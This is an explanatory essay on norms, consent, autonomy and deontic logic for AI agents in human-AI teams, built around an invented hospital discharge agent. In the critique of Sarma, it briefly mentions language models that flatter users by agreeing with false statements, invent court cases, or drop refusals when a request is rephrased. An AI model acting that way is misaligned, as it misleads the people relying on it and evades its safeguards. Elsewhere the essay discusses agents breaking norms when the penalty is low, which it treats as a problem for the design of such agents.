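# Normative reasoning and autonomy of AI agents in human-AI teams

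## People and AI agents working as one team

A human-AI team is a group in which people and AI systems carry out a task together, each acting partly on their own judgement. The AI system is an agent, meaning that it chooses actions and carries them out, whereas a decision-support program advises a person who then acts. Normative reasoning means using laws, house rules and customs to work out what one must, may or must not do. People do this all day at work, mostly without noticing. An agent that books, orders and writes on people's behalf needs some similar ability, because its actions fall under many of the same rules.

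*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) describes AI agents as increasingly part of everyday groups and teams. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), they work as teammates and occasionally as managers who hand tasks to people. Much of the theory of how these agents should behave is older than the current systems. It comes largely from research on multi-agent systems, the branch of AI that studies how many agents interact, which took much of its vocabulary from law and moral philosophy.

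### Hybrid intelligence and its four challenges

In *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020) define hybrid intelligence as human and machine intelligence combined so that machines extend what people can do instead of replacing them, and the two together reach goals that neither could reach alone. They add that such a system must take into account human expertise and intentions, as well as ethical, legal and societal issues.

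*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* treats a rival definition, by Dellermann and colleagues (2019), as established. It requires that people and AI "collectively achieve superior results" and keep learning from each other. The two definitions overlap a good deal but differ in a way that matters for norms. A hospital team that discharged patients faster than people or software could alone, but leaked their files, would seem to meet Dellermann's definition, while Akata and colleagues' wording gives grounds for calling that team a failure.

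They divide the problem into four challenges: building systems that are collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable. According to the University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence*, these are also the research lines of a ten-year Dutch programme (2019–2029). The programme has funded part of the work on norms and consent.

People and machines are good at different things. To make use of the difference, an agent needs a model of its teammates. This includes what psychologists call a theory of mind, which represents what someone else believes and wants, and sometimes what that person believes about the agent's own plans. Earlier software for planning teamwork often coordinated only software agents. Akata and colleagues doubt that its results carry over to teams that include people, because people react differently to surprises and will not always take orders from an agent.

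Adaptivity is the ability to keep learning during the work, as tasks, preferences and team members change. It can conflict with safety, because a system that keeps learning can learn to behave unacceptably. Designers can build limits into the reward the system learns from, state them as explicit rules, or restrict what the system tries while exploring.

In discussing responsibility, Akata and colleagues separate ethical reasoning *about* a system from ethical reasoning *by* a system. Lawyers and designers do the first when they ask who is liable for a machine or which values its design should serve. In the second, which is more controversial, the machine itself works out what it ought to do. Law has a working precedent in programs that have for years applied encoded tax and social benefits legislation to large numbers of cases. But a person interprets the facts before such a program runs,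 and encoding legislation is so slow that it has blocked the approach in many other fields. Akata and colleagues also complain that most work on AI and law, and on AI and ethics, treats the decision-maker in isolation.

Explaining a decision is harder than printing a record of the computation behind it. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. They expect one or two causes, not the full chain, and a good explainer fits the answer to what the listener already knows.

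One of the agenda's scenarios illustrates this teamwork with a robot dog that keeps a teenage leukaemia patient company during long hospital stays. The robot answers simple questions about diet and the daily schedule by itself and passes harder medical questions to staff, choosing whom to ask by discipline, available knowledge and rapport with the patient. It also explains medical terms, remembers which ones it has already explained, and advises the specialists on the patient's mood. Akata and colleagues present the scenario as a preliminary illustration of future systems. It leaves open how the robot would separate simple questions from complex ones, which itself takes judgement because a question about diet can turn out to be a medical one.

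Some researchers think the word "teammate" overstates an AI system's role. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) imagines an AI system that joins a meeting of plant operators, justifies a warning it has issued and proposes remedies. On this view, the system can take part in the discussion, but it has no social status, and people must make the final decision and take responsibility for it. The evidence is also limited, because most studies have looked at one person working with one system, as *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out, while many actual systems are far larger. Findings about pairs may not hold for a hospital ward, where an agent deals with several people who want different things from it.

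### Sociotechnical systems, principals and agents

Whether an action is responsible depends on who else it affects and what those people may rightly expect. Researchers in multi-agent systems therefore model the whole sociotechnical system: the people, organisations and software agents that interact, and the norms that govern them. In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (2013), the computer scientist Munindar Singh applies this idea to the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project in which laboratories, universities, teachers and members of the public share buoys, underwater vehicles and data. The participants own their own instruments and none has authority over the others, so nobody can prescribe how each should decide, but the project can set rules for how they interact. Those rules could not refer to any particular technology, since nearly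 everything installed at the start would be obsolete before the project ended.

In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) divide a system of people and agents into two tiers. The social tier contains the principals, the people or organisations that make decisions in the system and on whose behalf agents act. The technical tier contains the agents and the databases, sensors and services they use. "Stakeholder" is a broader term that covers anyone with an interest in how the system works. When a hospital transfers a patient, for example, the nurse and the physician are principals. The patient is the stakeholder with the most at stake, but is generally not a principal because the patient doesn't make decisions in the system.

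Singh treats an agent as a computational surrogate of its principal. The agent follows policies that reflect the principal's preferences, and in that respect it is not independent of the principal. Other participants, however, can neither inspect those policies nor dictate the agent's behaviour. Principals can also act outside the system. For example, a scientist who has borrowed an instrument can publish its data on a website that the project does not control.

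Murukannaiah and colleagues argue that obeying its principal is not enough for an agent, because it may make mistakes in carrying out an ethical instruction or may follow an unethical one. In both cases, other people bear the consequences. Designers therefore have to consider both the rules of the system and how to build agents that can work within them.

### An invented example: a patient goes home

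In a hypothetical case, a doctor, a nurse and an AI agent prepare a patient's discharge from hospital. The agent drafts the discharge plan, books transport and writes to the family. Three norms apply: nobody may share the patient's health data without the patient's consent, a doctor must approve any change of medication, and the team must tell the family in time.

The agent's principals are the hospital, which runs it, and the doctor and nurse who give it instructions. The patient and the family are stakeholders, but only the patient can decide whether health data may leave the team. Even arranging transport, the most routine of the three tasks, involves that decision, because the transport firm will want to know whether the patient can sit up or needs a stretcher, which is health data.

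The discharge agent is a deliberately ordinary example. Much writing on the ethics of machines concerns trolley problems, in which an agent must choose between letting several people die and killing one. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, takes up Fried's (2012) criticism that such puzzles involve a lone individual, a single decision, and a short causal chain with consequences known for certain, and that they offer no way to scale the reasoning up to many varied cases. A discharge agent, by contrast, belongs to an institution, does the same job every week, and seldom knows exactly what will follow from a letter. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, remark that driving schools drill pupils in keeping their hands on the wheel rather than teaching them grand dilemmas.

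Even so, the three hospital norms can conflict and create dilemmas. Chopra and Singh look for the fault in the system. In *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean must either steal bread or let his sister's family starve, and they blame the society that left him only those choices. Applied to the ward, this means that the hospital is responsible for preventing some of the agent's hard cases by writing better rules, though this is little help to an agent already facing one.

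### What limits an agent

Three different things narrow down what the discharge agent does, and designers go wrong when they mistake one for another.

Physical constraints are limits that the agent cannot break. It cannot book a vehicle that does not exist. Designers can add artificial limits of the same sort, for instance a records system that releases no file until someone has registered the patient's consent. The literature calls this regimentation, as opposed to regulation, which means stating a norm and leaving compliance to the participants. Singh regiments interactions inside the system, rather like access control, so that they never occur without authorisation. For actions outside the system he relies on prohibitions backed by penalties, because nothing there can stop a participant. The agent's letter to the family falls somewhere in between. A lock can keep the agent out of a file,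 but once the agent has properly opened the file, that lock has no bearing on which facts end up in the letter. (A software lock is also a constraint only for as long as it holds.)

These researchers understand norms as limits that the agent can break, usually with consequences. In the course slides *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, Singh (2025) describes a norm as one party's legitimate expectation of another. It can be a law or a custom. For example, the rule on health data has legal force in many countries, while telling the family in time may only be decent practice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds norms that people rarely write down, such as knowing when to interrupt a colleague and when to stay silent.

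One of Singh's ocean scenarios shows why not every norm should be made impossible to break. A researcher breaches an agreement by reporting a severe algae bloom to the press on his own initiative, and the project lets him off because he acted to protect public health. If the system had made the breach impossible, the bloom would have stayed secret. The case also shows that the penalty for a breach is not automatic, since somebody looks at the circumstances before imposing it.

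People use their values to rank the options that are possible and break no norm. If the choice is between a shared ambulance at noon and a private car at five, somebody who cares most about privacy will wait for the car, while somebody who most wants to be home will take the ambulance. Murukannaiah and colleagues stress that these rankings change with the context. In their example, Charlie, who is visually impaired, puts safety above privacy when he travels alone, so his agent photographs the surroundings and shares the pictures with friends. When a trusted friend travels with him, the agent doesn't need to give up privacy in this way. Murukannaiah and colleagues propose that agents learn these preferences by watching what people do, because answers to hypothetical moral questions predict real behaviour poorly.

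An action can also conflict with values even when every norm allows it. Chopra and Singh imagine a car manufacturer that listens to passengers' conversations to target advertisements. This may breach no stated norm, but it intrudes on the passengers' privacy. Murukannaiah and colleagues list cases in which a norm conflicts with what the user values, and in those cases the agent cannot decide what to do just by considering constraints first, then norms, then values.

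### The kinds of norm

Deontic logic, the logic of what one must and may do, has three basic kinds of norm: obligation, prohibition and permission. Singh uses five types, each directed from one party to another: commitment, authorisation, prohibition, power and sanction. Prohibition is in both lists, so together they give seven terms, shown here with examples from the discharge.

- Obligation: a party must do something, as the team must tell the family in time.
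- Prohibition: a party must not do something, such as share health data without the patient's consent.
- Permission: a party may do something without breaking a norm, as the agent may choose between two suitable transport firms.
- Authorisation: one party permits another to perform a given action under stated conditions, as when the patient lets the agent tell the transport firm about the stretcher, and nothing more.
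- Commitment: one party owes another a result once a stated condition holds, as the firm owes the hospital a vehicle once it has confirmed the booking.
- Power: a party can change the norms between parties by declaring the change, as the doctor's approval turns a proposed dose into one that the nurse must give.
- Sanction: one party penalises another for a breach, as when the hospital drops a firm that passed on a patient's address.

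People and AI agents often have the power to do things they are not authorised to do. Singh describes an administrator who can create user accounts but is not authorised to do so without approval from the membership department. If she creates one anyway, the account works, though the project may later revoke it and penalise her. The discharge agent could be in the same position. If the hospital pharmacy fills any order that arrives through the records system, then an agent with write access has the power to change a patient's medication, regardless of the norm about doctors.

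The same kinds of norm can bind both people and agents. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes this for programming teams, where one norm would prohibit an agent from adding code that leaks private data. Agents would comply by taking norms into account in their decisions, rather than by having correct behaviour programmed into each of them separately. This design proposal assumes that agents can reason with the norms they receive.

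### Autonomous and responsible at once

In a hybrid intelligence system, people and AI agents solve complex tasks together, and all of them are expected to work autonomously and be responsible for their own actions (Apeiron, 2025, *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*). *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) explains that responsibility here means considering ethical and moral consequences. This sense of responsibility is less demanding than liability or blame, and a machine can plausibly meet it in part.

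Singh's paper on consent places the problem at run time, when the agent is acting, rather than in the checklists and practices that developers follow beforehand. He defines responsible autonomy as promoting one's own values and preferences without violating those of others. In practice, these two expectations conflict. An agent that asks permission for every step is hardly autonomous, and Apeiron and colleagues say it should not ask for consent to everything, because many actions need none. But if it never asks, other people have to live with its guesses about what they would accept.

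For example, a patient on the ward might be due to go home the next morning. The family lives two hours away, and the letter should go out that night. The patient is asleep, and nobody has recorded whether the family may know about the diagnosis. The agent has the address and the file, and it can send the letter.

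## What autonomy means for an agent in a team

The agent with the letter has a great deal of autonomy by one common measure, because nobody is supervising it and it can finish the job by itself, but it may have almost none by other measures. The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". In *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives*, Dybalova (2017) found no commonly agreed definition among the researchers who build agents.

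### Four senses of the word

In moral philosophy, autonomy is self-government. Autonomous people can ask whether what they want at the moment is a good reason to act, and then act on the answer. In Kant's version, the moral law binds people because they give it to themselves. The sleeping patient has autonomy in this sense, which is why nobody else may simply decide what the family learns.

Engineers often use "autonomy" in a more modest sense, to mean that a system works without human guidance. An agent has this kind of autonomy towards its user when it can choose its next action without the user stepping in. It comes in degrees, and even a thermostat has some. It doesn't depend on whether the agent's choices are good.

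Castelfranchi and Falcone (2003), whose analysis Dybalova summarises, treat autonomy as a relation between an agent, some other party, and a particular action or goal, so a claim that an agent is autonomous must specify from whom and in what matter. The discharge agent is autonomous from the nurse in choosing between two transport firms, but not from the doctor in anything to do with medication. It also depends on the transport firm, since it cannot drive anybody home. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish this need for other parties' help from the discretion an agent has while working for somebody. D'Inverno and Luck are dissatisfied with a purely relative notion and argue that an autonomous system must generate its own goals. The discharge agent would presumably fail their test even if it worked alone, because its goals come from the hospital.

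Norm autonomy, which Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum described in 1999, is the ability to recognise a norm and to adopt or break it for reasons. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) divides this into three steps: recognising the norm, deciding whether to follow it, and adapting one's behaviour if so. An agent unaware of norms can still behave well, but only because something outside it blocks the alternatives. The survey also describes value-aware agents, which can reason about the values a norm supports and so take part in revising it.

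Freedom from supervision and norm autonomy can vary separately, as two versions of the discharge agent show. The first has plenty of freedom from supervision, since it works all night with nobody checking its letters. Its software blocks access to a diagnosis until someone has registered the patient's consent, but the agent has no norm autonomy because it has no representation of the rule behind that restriction. The second has little freedom from supervision, since it cannot send anything without the nurse's signature. But it shows a fair amount of norm autonomy when it detects that the duty to tell the family in time conflicts with the rule on health data, drafts a letter that gives the time of discharge and leaves out the diagnosis, and tells the nurse why.

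Designers can also remove norm autonomy unintentionally. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews one method that deletes any plan that would break a prohibition, and another, NoA, that keeps such actions available but labels them as forbidden. Only NoA lets the agent deliberately break a norm when norms conflict. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) argues that an agent is sometimes better off breaking a norm, because complying would prevent it from achieving an important goal or following a more important norm.

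What counts as a reason to follow or break a norm matters a good deal. According to *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018), researchers generally agree that agents in open systems may break a norm when they would be better off accepting the sanction. Castelfranchi (2013) thinks this misses the purpose of norms, which is for people to comply from a sense of duty, because respecting norms is right, and not only to avoid a sanction. An agent that disclosed diagnoses whenever the fine was low enough would be norm-autonomous on the first account, but it would be unacceptable on a hospital ward.

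### From responsible design to responsible conduct

Singh focuses on responsibility for what an agent does while it runs, unlike studies of whether algorithms that advise on prison sentences or loans treat groups fairly. In those studies the surrounding institution is largely fixed, since someone adjusting a loan algorithm cannot easily change the banking system. Singh does not dispute the value of what developers do before an agent acts, but an agent acting for its user affects other people while it runs, often with no person in between. Its developers cannot know in advance who those people will be or what they would mind. In his example, an agent is about to post a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. Alice has agreed, but the agent still needs her friends' consent, and Singh bases his whole account on the concept of consent.

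Like Murukannaiah and colleagues, he wants designers to work on both the system's rules and the agents. But he thinks fixed constraints seldom work for either in a complex setting, so the participants have to govern one another as they go along.

This explains Singh's impatience with trolley problems. Unlike the person at the switch, the agent on the ward does not know whether the patient would object, how the family would react, or whether waiting until seven in the morning would do any harm. It could find out some of this, and doing so is part of acting responsibly. Singh also says that trolley problems are "rigged" to promote a view of ethics that plays down consequences, while people and realistic AI systems have to handle uncertainty and trade off risks over the long run.

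Singh's paper proposes a research programme and reports no working system. Five years earlier, Dybalova had tried to answer the empirical question of whether norms can steer a mixed team while the team is working.

### Norms that set both the goal and the freedom

Dybalova defines autonomy as the freedom to select a course of action, and calls it flexible when the amount of freedom varies with the context. In her framework, a team receives a group norm that sets a goal, a deadline and a penalty, but not how to reach the goal. One member, either a person or a software agent, splits the group norm into individual obligations and decides how to share the penalty if the team fails. The more norms this coordinator adds, the less freedom the others have. In one of her examples, a family prepares a surprise birthday breakfast for the mother. The father assigns the shopping and the present, makes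 the pancakes himself, and bans the son from watching television if he doesn't do the shopping.

She tested the framework with Colored Trails, a research game played on a board of coloured tiles. Players can move to a neighbouring tile only if they hold a chip of its colour, and they can ask one another for chips. In her version, a team of four had to surround a target tile from four sides before a deadline, and a coordinator gave each player a position. In half of the planned games, the coordinator was "flexible" and could also order or forbid a player to use a colour and oblige everybody to accept requests for chips. Another norm set a fine for flexible coordinators who imposed more than one colour rule on the same player. The software players received the norms as code, and the people received them in English, with the penalty in points.

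In the first study, 20 participants played in pairs, each pair with two software players, for eight games of up to five minutes. The teams reached their goal in 42.5% of games. In the second study, five people who already knew the game each played six games with three software players. Dybalova gave them fewer rules and more time to set up, and arranged the boards to make chips of some colour scarce, which gave the coordinator a reason to restrict people. The success rate rose to 53.3%. Participants also rated statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). They felt they understood the rules (1.36 in the first study, 1.13 in the second) but were less impressed by the teamwork (2.03 and 2.10). Flexible coordinators became more confident that they could ensure success (from 2.25 to 1.67).

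Dybalova concludes that norms can coordinate mixed teams and vary how much freedom their members have. The experiments show that this is possible, but they don't show that norms work better than plain instructions, because no game was played without norms. Some software players froze because of faults, and in one game a deadline passed before the players could move.

The comparison between human and software coordinators is weaker still, partly because people generally took over as coordinators in the later games, when everybody had had more practice. In the discussion of the second study, Dybalova writes that participants were happier with the teamwork under human coordinators, but her tables show the reverse, with scores of 1.90 under software and 2.33 under people (lower is better). Teams did reach the goal more often under people, in 60% of games compared with about 47% under software.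 With five participants, neither difference means much.

The comments and interviews showed that people disliked breaking a norm even when it helped the team, and that most ignored the size of the penalty. The software players were built to handle conflicts between norms by ranking them by penalty and deadline, but people found such conflicts unfair. One participant, who had to finish on a white tile but lost points for stepping on it, commented, "Halved final score. :(" Participants were competitive towards the other person on the team but hardly noticed the software players until one stopped working. Most then made excuses for it or blamed themselves.

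The people in these games treated a norm as binding, while the software weighed the penalty for breaking it, which matches Castelfranchi's distinction between duty and price. A coordinator who relies on penalties will therefore misjudge the people on the team, as Dybalova found. She recommends fewer sanctions for people and more explanation of the goals. The software, however, behaves well only as long as the penalties are high enough.

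### Autonomy shared through care

In Dybalova's game, a coordinator can extend or restrict autonomy. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, objects to accounts that consider only who is in control. Parks draws on the feminist ethics of care, which starts from the fact that everyone depends on other people, and on the related idea of relational autonomy. On this view, people can live by their own values only if others recognise them, support them and are accountable for how they treat them. Parks considers whether a machine could be a moral agent less important than whether using an AI system expands or reduces the ways people notice and meet one another's needs.

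To answer it, Parks checks whether anybody is attending to the person in need, how the system changes who depends on whom, and whether those affected can hold a recognisable party to account. Parks then looks more closely using four phases of care from the political theorist Joan Tronto: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently, and letting the person receiving care respond. The discharge agent might do well on the first and third, since it spots that the family needs to know and writes a clear letter. It would do badly on the second if nobody on the night shift knew the letter was going out, and on the fourth if the family had no one to ring.

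Parks's main example of failure is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its software detected her six seconds before the impact and reclassified her several times, but it was designed not to brake in an emergency unless the safety driver intervened. The driver was not paying enough attention. Parks writes that the sensors had registered an object but nobody had noticed a vulnerable person.

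Parks also uses the trolley problem. A car that kills its passenger to save several pedestrians may minimise deaths, but the passenger never agreed to die for them. Singh's dismissal of trolley cases seems a little too quick, since this one is about consent, which is his own subject.

On this account, an AI system is acceptable when it works as a "care prosthesis", a tool that extends a caregiver's abilities without taking over the relationship. The robot QT meets this condition when therapists use it with autistic children, because the therapist stays in the room and every session ends with practice between people. Parks thinks companion robots sold to lonely adults often fail it. The test is whether the caring could continue without the AI, perhaps more slowly or less precisely. If it could not, the system is close to replacing the people. Parks proposes that developers record their answers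 in a Care-Impact Assessment before a product reaches the market.

The subtraction test fits the discharge agent well enough, since the ward could write its own letters. It gives the wrong result for software that translates between a nurse and a patient who share no language. They could hardly talk without the software, yet it replaces neither of them. "Shared" moral agency also involves less sharing than the title suggests. The AI system contributes perception and calculation, while people do the apologising, explaining and repairing, so a critic could reply that nothing moral is shared.

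### The case against the word "team"

Sarma (2026) takes roughly that position in *Agency and Architectural Limits* and claims to prove it. Sarma uses the word "agent" more narrowly than multi-agent researchers do, only for a system that norms can govern, and argues that language models cannot be agents in this sense, however capable they become.

Sarma first distinguishes norms from rules. A rule forbids a listed output, whereas a norm such as "do not assert without evidence" applies in endlessly many situations, so no finite list of rules can replace it. Sarma then sets two conditions for being governed by norms. The system must hold some boundaries absolutely, so that no gain of any other kind can justify crossing them (Sarma calls this incommensurability). It must also be able to halt when a boundary is under threat, even if continuing has the highest expected value. The alarm that triggers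 the halt cannot itself be a piece of reasoning, because it would then rely on the capacity it was checking and would need a second monitor, then a third, and so on. Sarma compares the alarm to pain, which makes a person pull their hand off a stove before deliberating, and to a watchdog timer, which resets a computer when its software hangs.

The next premise is that reinforcement learning from human feedback combines accuracy, politeness and safety into a single score. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings as a score, and training pushes the first model towards higher scores. If accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user is normally worth 10, Sarma says, the system will give up accuracy as soon as pleasing the user is worth 101. On this view, everything such a system does is maximising, and it has no separate mechanism that could stop it,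 so it fails both conditions.

Sarma anticipates the objection that engineers can add hard constraints, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs. Sarma replies that a filter controls the model from outside, so needing one confirms that the model does not govern itself. A filter also covers only the cases on its list. Another objection is that norms might govern the person and the AI system together, as a hybrid agent, even if they do not govern the system alone. Sarma replies that a microscope contributes to a diagnosis without sharing responsibility for it. The AI system cannot justify or retract its output, so in Sarma's view the supposed team is one person managing a complicated instrument.

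The premise about training looks like the weakest. A language model writing a letter does not normally consult the score used in training. It computes probabilities for the next word from fixed weights, and the surrounding software picks one. Training maximised something, but it doesn't follow that the finished model is maximising it now. Sarma relies on this very distinction to explain why human beings, whom evolution shaped for reproductive fitness, still count as agents. Evolution produced creatures that carry out their adaptations, without working out at each moment what would maximise their fitness. The same could be true of a trained network. (The premise fits better where software generates many answers and returns the one with the highest score.)

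The argument from the single score also proves less than it is meant to. A program can discard every forbidden action before choosing the best of what remains, and then no number of points will bring a discarded action back. Sarma would again call this external management, but that objection is about where the constraint sits, not about optimisation. In an agent made of a model, a set of permissions and ordinary code, it isn't obvious what counts as outside. Sarma admits that the watchdog timer is external to the software it resets, but insists that a genuine agent's alarm would be built in. The discharge agent, with its lock on the patient records, is a mixed system, and Sarma concedes that it is an open design question whether a part that does not optimise could supply the missing alarm in such a system.

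The conditions are also in tension. If norms depend so heavily on context that no list can capture them, detecting a breach takes judgement. For example, seeing that "she will need her insulin at six" discloses a diagnosis requires knowing what insulin is for. An alarm that involves no reasoning would miss this disclosure unless it worked by trained recognition, which neural networks are good at.

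As evidence, Sarma cites language models that agree with users' false statements, invent court cases, or drop a refusal when someone rephrases the request. These failures are real, and they are a good reason not to treat a trained refusal as a guarantee. But the behaviour alone cannot support both of Sarma's conclusions: that people who do such things have the capacity to stop and failed to use it, and that models which do them lack the capacity.

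The proof therefore fails, but parts of the position hold without it. A filter does not grasp the principle behind its list, and it is reasonable to say that people must answer for what the agent does. The microscope is a poor comparison because it cannot choose to write to a patient's family, as the agent can. But being able to choose actions does not make the agent able to compensate anybody. Sarma's account assigns separate responsibilities to designers, deployers and operators, who on the ward would include the firm that built the agent, the hospital that installed it, and the nurse.

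Sarma's warning about the nurse does not depend on the proof either. If only people can answer for the result, they need time to judge it, but organisations tend to raise quotas as software produces more. A nurse who must approve forty letters in an hour will check only that each has a name, a date and a phone number.

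## How norms are represented and conflicts between them settled

A nurse who has an hour to approve forty letters cannot weigh the norms against each other in every one. For the agent to do some of this weighing before a letter reaches her, it needs the ward's norms in a form it can reason with and a way to proceed when it cannot satisfy them all.

### Where a team's norms come from

The norms on the ward come from law, house rules, agreements and custom, and the origin of a norm determines who can change it. The hospital's management can change a house rule, but it cannot change data protection law or give consent on the patient's behalf.

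Many norms also depend on the relationship between the parties. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot whose user writes that they feel lonely and depressed. The chatbot declines to discuss the user's personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This reply could be a sensible limit for a maths tutor but would look like a fault in a mental-health screener. A list of acceptable and unacceptable sentences could not distinguish the two cases, because the wording is the same in both.

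One model sorts what people expect of a relationship into four functions. Care means helping according to need, with no particular return expected. In a transaction, both sides keep track of what they give and get. Hierarchy coordinates people with unequal authority, and mating covers finding and keeping sexual partners. Each kind of relationship calls for some of these functions and excludes others. Most people think a parent who leaves their child hungry does something much worse than a restaurant owner who doesn't feed someone who can't pay. The norms can also differ between the two sides of a relationship, since a boss may give orders to an employee but not the other way round.

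The discharge agent has several such relationships at once. It may bargain with the transport firm over the price, but it would be wrong to bargain with the patient over her pain relief. It takes instructions from the doctor but gives none. Earp and colleagues also call human-AI relationships "layered", because the company behind the system shapes what it does. The discharge agent, for example, seems to be looking after the patient but also works for a hospital that needs her bed.

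The evidence for the model comes from relationships between people. In an American sample, the norms that people attached to a relationship predicted their moral judgements better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence did. Earp and colleagues raise but do not settle the question of whether people carry these norms over to AI systems. They also stress that the model describes what people expect, and does not show that the expectations are right. A designer can use the model to find out which norms a patient will assume the agent follows, but still has to decide which of them the agent should follow.

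Norms can also depend on past events. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, describe a supplier who can serve only one customer at a time while two keep asking. A fixed rule either permanently excludes one customer or lets the supplier ignore the same one forever. A norm based on whose turn it is ensures that both are served. A usable representation therefore has to include conditions, roles and some record of past events.

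### Obligation, permission and prohibition as a logic

Deontic logic became a branch of symbolic logic in 1951, with the work of the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), the most cited and studied system is standard deontic logic. It starts from one operator, O, where O p means "it is obligatory that p", and defines the others from it (¬ means "not"):

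- Permission: P p = ¬O¬p. Something is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory.
- Prohibition: F p = O¬p. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory.
- Option: p is optional if neither p nor ¬p is obligatory.

One axiom is O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case. Another axiom, usually called D, is O p → ¬O¬p. By the definition of permission, this is equivalent to O p → P p, so whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Equivalently, nobody is ever obliged both to do something and not to do it. The axioms don't allow p to be inferred from O p, because people break their obligations.

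Logicians usually interpret these formulas by imagining all possible worlds and marking as acceptable those in which everybody does what they ought to. Something is obligatory if it happens in all the acceptable worlds, permitted if it happens in at least one, and forbidden if it happens in none. Axiom D is then the assumption that at least one acceptable world exists.

That assumption can fail on the ward. Suppose the patient will need insulin on the evening after she gets home, and her family has to arrange for it. Telling them in time what to prepare would reveal that she needs insulin, and so that she has diabetes, which she has not agreed to share. There is no possible world in which the team both tells the family what they need to know tonight and keeps the diagnosis private.

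*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) defines a norm conflict as two things that are each obligatory but not possible together. Deleting axiom D doesn't make the system safe to use. If telling the family means disclosing the diabetes, then a duty to tell them is also a duty to disclose it. The system combines this with the duty not to disclose it, producing a duty to both disclose and not disclose it, which is a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies every statement, everything becomes obligatory, including tearing up the letter and doubling the patient's dose. Logicians call this normative explosion. An agent that reasons about norms needs a way to prevent a conflict from making everything obligatory, and a way to decide what to do about the conflict itself.

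### Chisholm's puzzle

Standard deontic logic also gets into trouble without any real conflict. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm drew attention to duties that arise from breaking other duties, now known as contrary-to-duty obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* illustrates them with a promise. On Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays. Let k stand for keeping the promise and a for apologising on Saturday. Four statements seem true together:

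- You ought to keep your promise: O k.
- It ought to be that if you keep it, you don't apologise: O(k → ¬a).
- If you don't keep it, you ought to apologise: ¬k → O a.
- You don't keep it: ¬k.

The first two statements give O¬a, because obligation distributes over the conditional. The last two give Oa by ordinary logic. You therefore ought to apologise and ought not to, which axiom D rules out. Nobody who heard the story would think the friend had made impossible demands, so the fault must lie in the formulas or the logic.

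Dropping axiom D leaves both O a and O¬a in place, which again makes everything obligatory. Rewriting the conditionals fails for a different reason. If the duty to apologise becomes O(¬k → a), it follows from O k alone, and so does a duty to set fire to your friend's house if you break your promise. The original formulas also yield O(k ∧ a), an odd duty both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it.

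Carmo and Jones proposed a more elaborate solution in 2002 that distinguishes what ideally ought to happen from what ought to happen given what is already settled. Ideally, you ought to keep your promise and not apologise, but once it is settled that you won't keep it, you actually ought to apologise. These are two kinds of obligation, so they don't contradict each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that the two obligations can't both guide action, since you can't fulfil both. It seems more natural to say that one ordinary duty replaces another as time passes.

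Time matters for an agent that acts step by step, because it needs to know what to do now, after a norm has been violated. Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply after such a violation, are common at work. For example, a hospital forbids staff to leak health data and also has a procedure for leaks. An agent that could not represent the two together would have no guidance once something had gone wrong.

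### Rules with exceptions and a priority order

In defeasible logic, by contrast, most rules hold only until something stronger overrides them. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) defines a theory in this logic as facts, rules and a priority order, written (F, R, >). Facts are statements beyond dispute. Strict rules allow no exceptions, while defeasible rules give a conclusion that typically holds unless there is evidence against it. Defeaters can block a conclusion but cannot establish its opposite. For example, a note that an address may be out of date could block the conclusion that the agent must write to that address, without making it wrong to do so.

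*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) applies this machinery to obligations and permissions. The priority order matters only when two rules both apply and their conclusions are opposites. Here is a small set of rules for the ward:

- Family rule: if the patient goes home in the morning, the agent must send the family the letter tonight.
- Privacy rule: if the letter contains health data, the agent must not send it.
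- Consent rule: if the patient goes home in the morning and has agreed that the family may have the data, the agent must send the letter.
- Withdrawal rule: if she has since withdrawn her agreement, the agent must not send it.

The hospital ranks four rules, from highest to lowest, as the withdrawal rule, the consent rule, the privacy rule and the family rule. Tonight's facts are that the patient goes home in the morning and the letter mentions insulin. The family and privacy rules both apply, and the privacy rule ranks higher, so the agent must not send the letter.

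Now suppose the nurse finds a note in the file recording that, before going to sleep, the patient said her family could know about the diabetes. The consent rule now applies too, and since it outranks the privacy rule, the agent must send the letter. If a later entry records that she changed her mind, the answer changes back. Unlike in classical logic, new information can remove a conclusion here, and nobody has to edit the rules.

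If there is no consent, the agent could also cut the sentence about insulin. The privacy rule would then no longer apply, and the family rule would require the shorter letter. But the rules only classify letters that somebody has already thought of, so the agent needs another way to come up with the shorter one. Somebody also still has to ask the patient about the insulin when she wakes up.

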